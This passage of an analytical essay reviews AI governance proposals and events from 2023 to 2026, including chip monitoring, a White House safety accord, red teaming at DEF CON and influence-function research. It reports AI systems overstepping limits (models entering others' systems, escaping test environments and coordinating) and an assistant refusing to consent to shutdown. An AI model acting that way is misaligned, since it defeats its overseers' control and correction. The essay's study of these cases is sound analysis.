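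The essay's second regime includes something similar, but only as a method that "might be applied" between two rival powers. Yudkowsky made everything else depend on it, and his order is better because a government that knows where the chips are can add tests and licences later. Without that knowledge, it can test only the companies that come forward. The plan's weakness is the threshold, since the same capability needs fewer chips as methods improve, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Jeffrey Ladish, who would soon help strip Llama 2 of its safety training, hoped AGI would need more than a thousand H100s but was not confident of it.

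### What the essay left out

Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy complained instead, in a letter to *Foreign Affairs* (November/December 2023), that Bremmer and Suleyman had ignored a decade of policy work. He had already told them so at the Council on Foreign Relations, citing work at the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Suleyman joked that his co-author was "terrible at research". Bremmer replied that officials had been working on AI but their leaders had not made it a priority. He said that in decades of talking to leaders he had almost never heard the subject come up, but in the past year it had come up every time.

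That may be true of presidents, but it doesn't excuse the omissions. The essay covers the EU's AI Act, Britain's voluntary approach and the G7's new forum, but not the AI principles the OECD adopted in 2019, which the G20 drew on that same year, or China's rules for generative AI, which had taken effect the day before the essay appeared. These gaps matter because the essay calls for "starting from scratch". Suleyman did not stick to that at the panel, where he said existing regulators could make a lot of progress. He strongly agreed with Toner that bodies such as the aviation regulator should handle AI in their own fields, and called himself "a big fan of the EU's approach". He thought new law was needed mainly for autonomy and self-improvement, which no existing regime covered.

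### Consent and compulsion

Two of the five principles are in tension. If a single defector can break the regime, as the essay claims, then governments have to be able to compel everyone. But if companies are signatories, each of them has to agree. A company could demand weaker rules in return for signing, and its bargaining position would improve as others signed, because the last holdout could still break the regime. Every new laboratory could make the same demand.

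Making it harder to leave does not solve this, since it would not affect companies that never joined. Governments could cut holdouts off from chips or customers. That might work, but companies would then comply because of the threat, and signing an agreement would add little.

In a more workable plan, companies would help draft the rules because they know the technology, but the law would bind them with or without their consent. The state veto is a step toward this, but Bremmer and Suleyman never settled the matter. On the day their essay called for companies to be signatories, Bremmer told PBS he did not know whether the arrangement would include them "as treaty signatories". That December, their *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, stated more firmly that governments should make companies parties to international agreements.

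In between, Bremmer told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "not super comfortable" with companies and governments ruling together. He accepted the arrangement because he didn't believe there were ten years to get things right. Urgency is a good reason to bring companies in early, but it doesn't motivate them to accept rules that cost them money.

### Three duties Suleyman wanted in law

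Suleyman was more specific when 80,000 Hours asked him in September 2023 which of the White House commitments should become compulsory. He named three duties, the last of which he had added himself.

The first was an audit of scale, which would require developers to disclose the size of their latest model. This is the easiest to enforce because compute can be measured, and governments took it up. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. Inflection-2 would have been right at that threshold. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

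The second duty was to keep models from helping people without specialist knowledge to make bombs or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Suleyman thought such capabilities were "pretty easy to document". A regulator could easily list forbidden subjects, but would also have to decide how much help is too much when the same biology is in textbooks.

Third, he wanted to keep AI out of elections. He thought nobody should be able to ask Pi how it would vote, or even how two candidates differed. He accepted that voters would lose useful information, but preferred to take it "all off the table". He also conceded that people would use open models for campaigning anyway. For enforcement, he suggested that the large providers forbid electioneering in their terms of service, which are company policy rather than law.

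None of the three covers autonomy or self-improvement, the two capabilities he had told the same interviewer would bring an existential threat closer.

### The three regimes in late 2026

The scientific body now exists but is weaker than Suleyman wanted. Bremmer sat on the United Nations advisory group that recommended it in 2024, and the General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel publishes assessments, but it has no right to enter a laboratory and does not cover military uses. The United States, which has the leading laboratories, voted against appointing the panel's members. A separate group of experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, does similar work for the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's AI summit of November 2023. They too rely on published research and whatever companies choose to disclose.

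The second regime has reached the stage of talks. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within days, Trump was rejecting calls for further cooperation (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). When he met President Xi again in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

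No third party inspects either country's data centres. American chip controls use the choke point the essay identified, but the United States imposes them on China unilaterally. Suleyman told the Council on Foreign Relations that they amounted to "a declaration of economic war" and "a great lever" for bringing China to the table. Toner worried that cutting off finished chips would push other countries to build supply chains without American parts. In December 2025 Trump made a trade concession, agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The agreement did not provide for inspections.

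Nothing like the Geotechnology Stability Board exists. Several governments have AI safety institutes that test models and compare methods, but no international body can order a model taken down. Such a board would have had incidents to handle. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The public learned of these cases from the companies involved.

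The American response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Each company is to set up four layers of control:

1. Monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team to check that the monitoring works.
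3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

The nearest American equivalent of Suleyman's proposal is the Trump AI accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with it and circulated the draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. It had no penalties and originally no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves. Microsoft, where Suleyman now works, is not part of the accord, because its chief executive attended the lunch where the others agreed to it but did not sign.

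The companies have since agreed to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a published plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor whom a company has chosen and can dismiss is better than none, though it falls well short of the regulators with direct access to models that Bremmer and Suleyman had in mind.

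### Distillation as a test

A dispute three weeks before the accord shows how hard "impermeable" would be to achieve. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models by distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which doesn't require stealing weights or smuggling chips.

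The two governments don't agree that distillation is an offence. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms, but it is common and not in itself illegal. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even if it was only one factor, distillation let Chinese developers use ordinary customer accounts to obtain some of what export controls were meant to keep from China.

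Even if all six American signatories had complied fully, this gap would have remained, because the companies copying their models had signed nothing. Chip controls still limit distillation, since the copying developer needs computing power to train on the models' answers. The know-your-customer rules in the essay would also make distillation slower and more expensive by forcing buyers to hide who they are and spread their questions over many accounts. But the rules can't stop it completely while the models are on sale, because the copier trains on the same answers that customers pay for.

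## Tests, forecasts and debate in the same week

How strict such rules need to be depends partly on what the models can do and how fast they are improving. In August 2023 people disagreed about both, often after looking at the same few examples. The newsletter that discussed Suleyman's proposals also covered a paper on whether GPT-4 could reason, a mass attempt to break chatbots, a method for tracing a model's answers to its training texts, and a debate about whether AI would kill everyone.

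### Could GPT-4 reason?

Arkoudas (2023), a computer scientist at the medical AI company Dyania Health, made the boldest claim, concluding in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning". He meant mainly deduction, which is drawing and justifying conclusions that must be true if the premises are. He reported that GPT-4 solved none of his 21 problems, most of them written from scratch so that they could not have been in its training data.

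Many of the problems Arkoudas gave GPT-4 were easy. It picked two numbers, 1,405 and 1,421, multiplied them and was off by 480. When he gave it a woman's heart rate at 9 a.m. and her blood pressure at 7 p.m., and told it she had died at 11 p.m., it could not say for certain whether she had been alive at noon. He also asked for a case where P implies Q but some object has property P and not Q, which is impossible. GPT-4 offered one, conceded under questioning that there might be none, and then produced a "proof" that there was. The explanations troubled Arkoudas more than the wrong answers. He argued that a person who kept making these mistakes would lack basic concepts, not just be careless.

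Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, then gave GPT-4 three of the problems, along with general instructions to set out the background, its assumptions and its step-by-step thinking before answering. It got all three right. Such instructions can help because a language model writes one small piece of text at a time and does another round of computation for each piece.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models, called this anecdotal. He replied that three successes proved nothing because the system's answers vary, and that Howard's instructions might fail on other problems. He added that the model might have memorised the answers, or OpenAI might have updated it. Mowshowitz answered that showing a system doing something is enough to prove that it can, provided that it didn't take a thousand tries.

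Mowshowitz was right about "can", because one genuine success refutes a claim of utter incapacity. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the working is correct as well as the answer, and Arkoudas had designed his problems to rule out memorisation. Marcus had the better case on reliability. A system that solved such problems only 37% of the time would still get three in a row about one time in twenty, so Howard's test gives very little evidence of how often GPT-4 succeeded.

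The 21 failures are better evidence about GPT-4's reasoning, but they don't justify the paper's title, "GPT-4 Can't Reason." Arkoudas chose the problems by hand and reported conversations instead of success rates. He acknowledged that GPT-4 might answer differently on another run, although in his experience the errors tended to recur. His evidence supports the claim that GPT-4 often failed simple, plainly stated problems.

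A test published the same month was better suited to measuring reliability. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) describes 105 science and maths problems, all written before testing began, and reports every result. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University, and Scott Aaronson was on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI. They gave GPT-4 either Wolfram Alpha, a calculating engine with a large store of facts, or Code Interpreter, which let it write and run programs. A year later, Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering, and published the results in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024).

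| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems with arbitrary details | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 problems needing no calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 numerical problems of more natural interest | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would have scored 22.6 on the second set, so GPT-4's results there were less impressive than they look. Davis and Aaronson called the systems "far from reliable" and warned that their test sets were too small and haphazard for statistical conclusions. GPT-4 also failed in odd places. It queried Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and gave up, although it could give the date without help. On another problem, it found a more elegant solution than Davis had.

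The jump to 90 out of 105 in 2024 was too large to attribute to marking. The problems had been online for a year, but Davis doubted that this explained much of the improvement. Most of the remaining errors involved spatial reasoning. For example, o1-preview did not account for the fact that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon cannot see the Earth.

By late 2026 nobody could reasonably say that such systems cannot reason. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam* that AI had contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Arkoudas had limited his verdict to GPT-4, but he also thought it implausible, though not impossible, that a system based on a language model would reason as well as a well-trained engineer.

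Reliability has improved much less. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates add up. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

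Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But the second figure is the relevant one for someone who wants a model to run unattended. Marcus's demand to count the failures has held up better than his doubts about what the models could do.

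### Red teaming at DEF CON

Red teams attack AI models to find failures that average scores don't show. In August 2023, the organisers of the AI Village at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, let the public do this to models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One organiser put the turnout at 2,450, the figure given in Mowshowitz's newsletter, but the final count was 2,244, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

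Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake or invent a law. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 attempts they thought had worked, and the judges accepted 2,702 of them.

The chatbots were easier to push into mistakes than into forbidden behaviour. ITPro Today reported success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for legal misinformation, and said the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules. These rates cover only the attempts people chose to submit, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

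The organisers published their full report in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its main findings. The most successful attempts were hard to distinguish from normal use, so people can unintentionally lead a model into telling them what they want to hear. The results cannot be used to rank the companies because the organisers did not label the data by vendor, and because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra layers of protection.

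Mowshowitz approved of the event, but it left him more worried about what developers would do with the results. If a few kinds of attack are very common and most are rare, testers will keep finding the common ones. Developers who patch each fault separately will have a system that looks safe but is still vulnerable to anyone creative or persistent enough to find the rare attacks. He expected these attackers to include future AI systems, which could search far more systematically than people do.

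A simple model gives an idea of how many faults could be left. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 kinds of fault, every attempt exposes one of them, and their frequency falls as 1/rank, so that the tenth commonest turns up a tenth as often as the commonest. The frequencies have to add up to one. The fault with rank r therefore turns up in 1/(9.79r) of attempts, where 9.79 is the sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/10,000. The chance that 2,450 independent attempts all miss it is:

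(1 − 1/(9.79r))²⁴⁵⁰

The testers would have about an 8% chance of missing the 100th most common fault and about a 78% chance of missing the 1,000th. On average they would find roughly 1,030 kinds of fault and miss nearly 9,000. If the developers fixed every fault found, about a third of new attempts like the old ones would still expose a fault. Finding the 1,000th fault as reliably as the 100th would take ten times as many attempts.

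The number of faults and the shape of the curve are assumptions, but the number of attempts is realistic. If we count the 2,702 accepted submissions as the attempts instead, the chance of missing the 1,000th fault is 76%. The true figure for a given curve would be higher, because attempts by people working on the same assigned challenges in the same room are not independent.

General fixes would change the result greatly. Suppose the 10,000 faults came from only 100 underlying causes, whose frequency also fell as 1/rank. The same 2,450 attempts would miss even the rarest cause less than 1% of the time, and repairing the causes would also remove thousands of faults no one had seen. Suleyman's suggestion of leaving weapons knowledge out of the training data is a fix of this sort. Developers can check whether a repair is general by bringing in new testers who haven't seen the old list.

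Later practice moved partly in this direction. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), participants at the 2024 event stopped looking for one-off prompts that worked on several models and focused on reporting flaws in a single model through a set process. But one lesson Microsoft's red team drew in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) was that AI safety and security will never be "solved".

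### Tracing an answer to its training texts

To repair a cause, developers have to know what it is. One place to look is the training data, and in August 2023 a team mostly from Anthropic published a way of doing this for large models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked how a model's answer would change if one more copy of a given text were added to its training. Retraining the model for every text would be hopelessly expensive. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model:

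I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- I(z) is the influence of the training text z on the answer.
- θ is the list of the model's trained parameters.
- f(θ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on z, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text.
- ∇ is the gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly.
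- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training loss curves around θ, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of the loss shows which way the text pushes the parameters. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹ gives how the trained parameters would shift if the text counted for slightly more. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of f gives the resulting change in the answer's probability. A large positive result means the text made the answer more likely.

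The difficulty is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Older methods avoided writing it out but could need thousands of steps, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, that part of H would have 10¹⁶ entries, while the two tables together have 2 × 10⁸. A correction then adjusts the scale of the result. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older methods and orders of magnitude faster.

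In the example that attracted the most attention, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the assistant's answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little else to do with it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene in which the computer HAL pleads with a crew that is about to leave it. Another influential text described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Mowshowitz placed the HAL scene in *2001*, but the characters are from the sequel, *2010*.

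This is good evidence that the larger model was drawing on themes as well as words. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was usually spread over many texts, which counts against the idea that a model just recites a few of them. The method cannot show whether anything in the model wants to survive, because it would produce the same list for a model that had only learned how such scenes usually go.

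The study also could not show how much the refusal owed to fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and this limit matters for safety. The assistant that refused had been fine-tuned, but the calculations used only pretrained models. The researchers searched only a fraction of the training data, and their estimate holds for small changes around the finished model, so it could miss cases where a text changes how the model organises what it knows.

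Mowshowitz also objected to the researchers' view in the paper that a model of the time was very unlikely to be only pretending to share human values. He asked why anyone would expect a model to share them in the first place, when training selects for outputs that people like. His question is fair, but influence functions don't answer it, because training texts could make a response more likely whether the model shares human values or only pretends to.

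Later research has partly examined when to believe the scores. *Under the Influence* (2026), published in November, points out that a text may score highly because it shares a feature with the question that isn't the one being studied. HAL's scene, for example, is about a machine facing abandonment, but it is also a polite conversation between a person and a computer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), also from that month, found that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and warned that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supported their claims. Retraining is still the most direct check, but it takes a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single chip. Influence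 functions are therefore useful for suggesting causes, which researchers then have to test another way.

### Hotz against Yudkowsky

None of these methods could show how a much more capable system would behave. George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore had to argue about that largely from first principles in the week's main debate, moderated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Hotz became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and later founded a self-driving company, comma.ai.

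Hotz first argued that an AI improving itself overnight in somebody's basement and taking over the world was an extraordinary claim, and that he saw no extraordinary evidence for it. Yudkowsky replied that his case did not need an overnight takeover. He argued that if humanity ends up sharing the planet with a great many minds that are smarter than people and don't care about them, people will lose, no matter how long those minds take to develop.

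Hotz also expected AIs to have conflicting aims and to fight one another, which would keep any one of them from dominating. Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently intelligent systems would avoid a wasteful war by making a deal that left humans out. Hotz doubted that machines would attack people for resources when so much unguarded matter was available elsewhere in the solar system. Yudkowsky answered that they would eventually use that too, along with the sunlight people need to live.

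Mowshowitz thought the first half went well but the second covered too many topics in too little depth. He praised Hotz for arguing in good faith but thought Hotz was badly mistaken in many places and missed several chances to give an interesting reply. Mowshowitz already shared most of Yudkowsky's views, so his assessment isn't neutral. Yudkowsky did make the stronger argument about speed as far as the final outcome goes. But speed matters a great deal to whether people can change that outcome, and Yudkowsky's own plan to monitor chips would work only if governments had time to carry it out.

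Some evidence has since emerged on the argument about cooperation. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test in 2026 coordinated without being told to, but they were all pursuing the same score, and Hotz was talking about AIs with different goals.

### Forecasts

The newsletter also carried two attempts to predict when powerful AI would arrive. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, had updated its interactive model for forecasting transformative AI. He defined this as AI that can cheaply automate scientific research or similar work, and that would dramatically speed up economic growth if widely used. With his own settings, the model gave even odds of transformative AI by 2034.

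The model extends past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate how much effective compute developers will have each year. It then compares this with a range of guesses about how much transformative AI would need. Barnett said this second part was by far the most uncertain. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, for instance, and transformative AI needed a thousand times more than expected, it would arrive six years later than forecast.

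Barnett argued that anyone who expects a long wait has to believe in a dramatic slowdown. That doesn't quite follow, because they might instead think transformative AI needs far more compute than he assumed, or something compute can't supply. But he thought his forecast might be conservative, because it left out the help AI itself would give to research.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put 90% probability on AGI arriving in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. This was a personal judgement, and Bengio wrote that AI researchers, who are used to controlled experiments, had to reason here more like social scientists. He thought that because of the uncertainty, scientists should be careful about what they claimed and governments should take precautions. Suleyman's figure of ten years for runaway models fell near the middle of Bengio's range.

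Both forecasts remain unresolved in late 2026, and opinion has moved towards the early end of Bengio's range without settling there. In November Patel, the moderator of the 2023 debate, said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason, though mathematics may be a favourable case because a computer can check a proof in a way it can't check most experiments. Later that month, in a discussion Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Barnett's 2034 lies between Patel's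 2030 and Erdil's 2040, though the three dates refer to different events.
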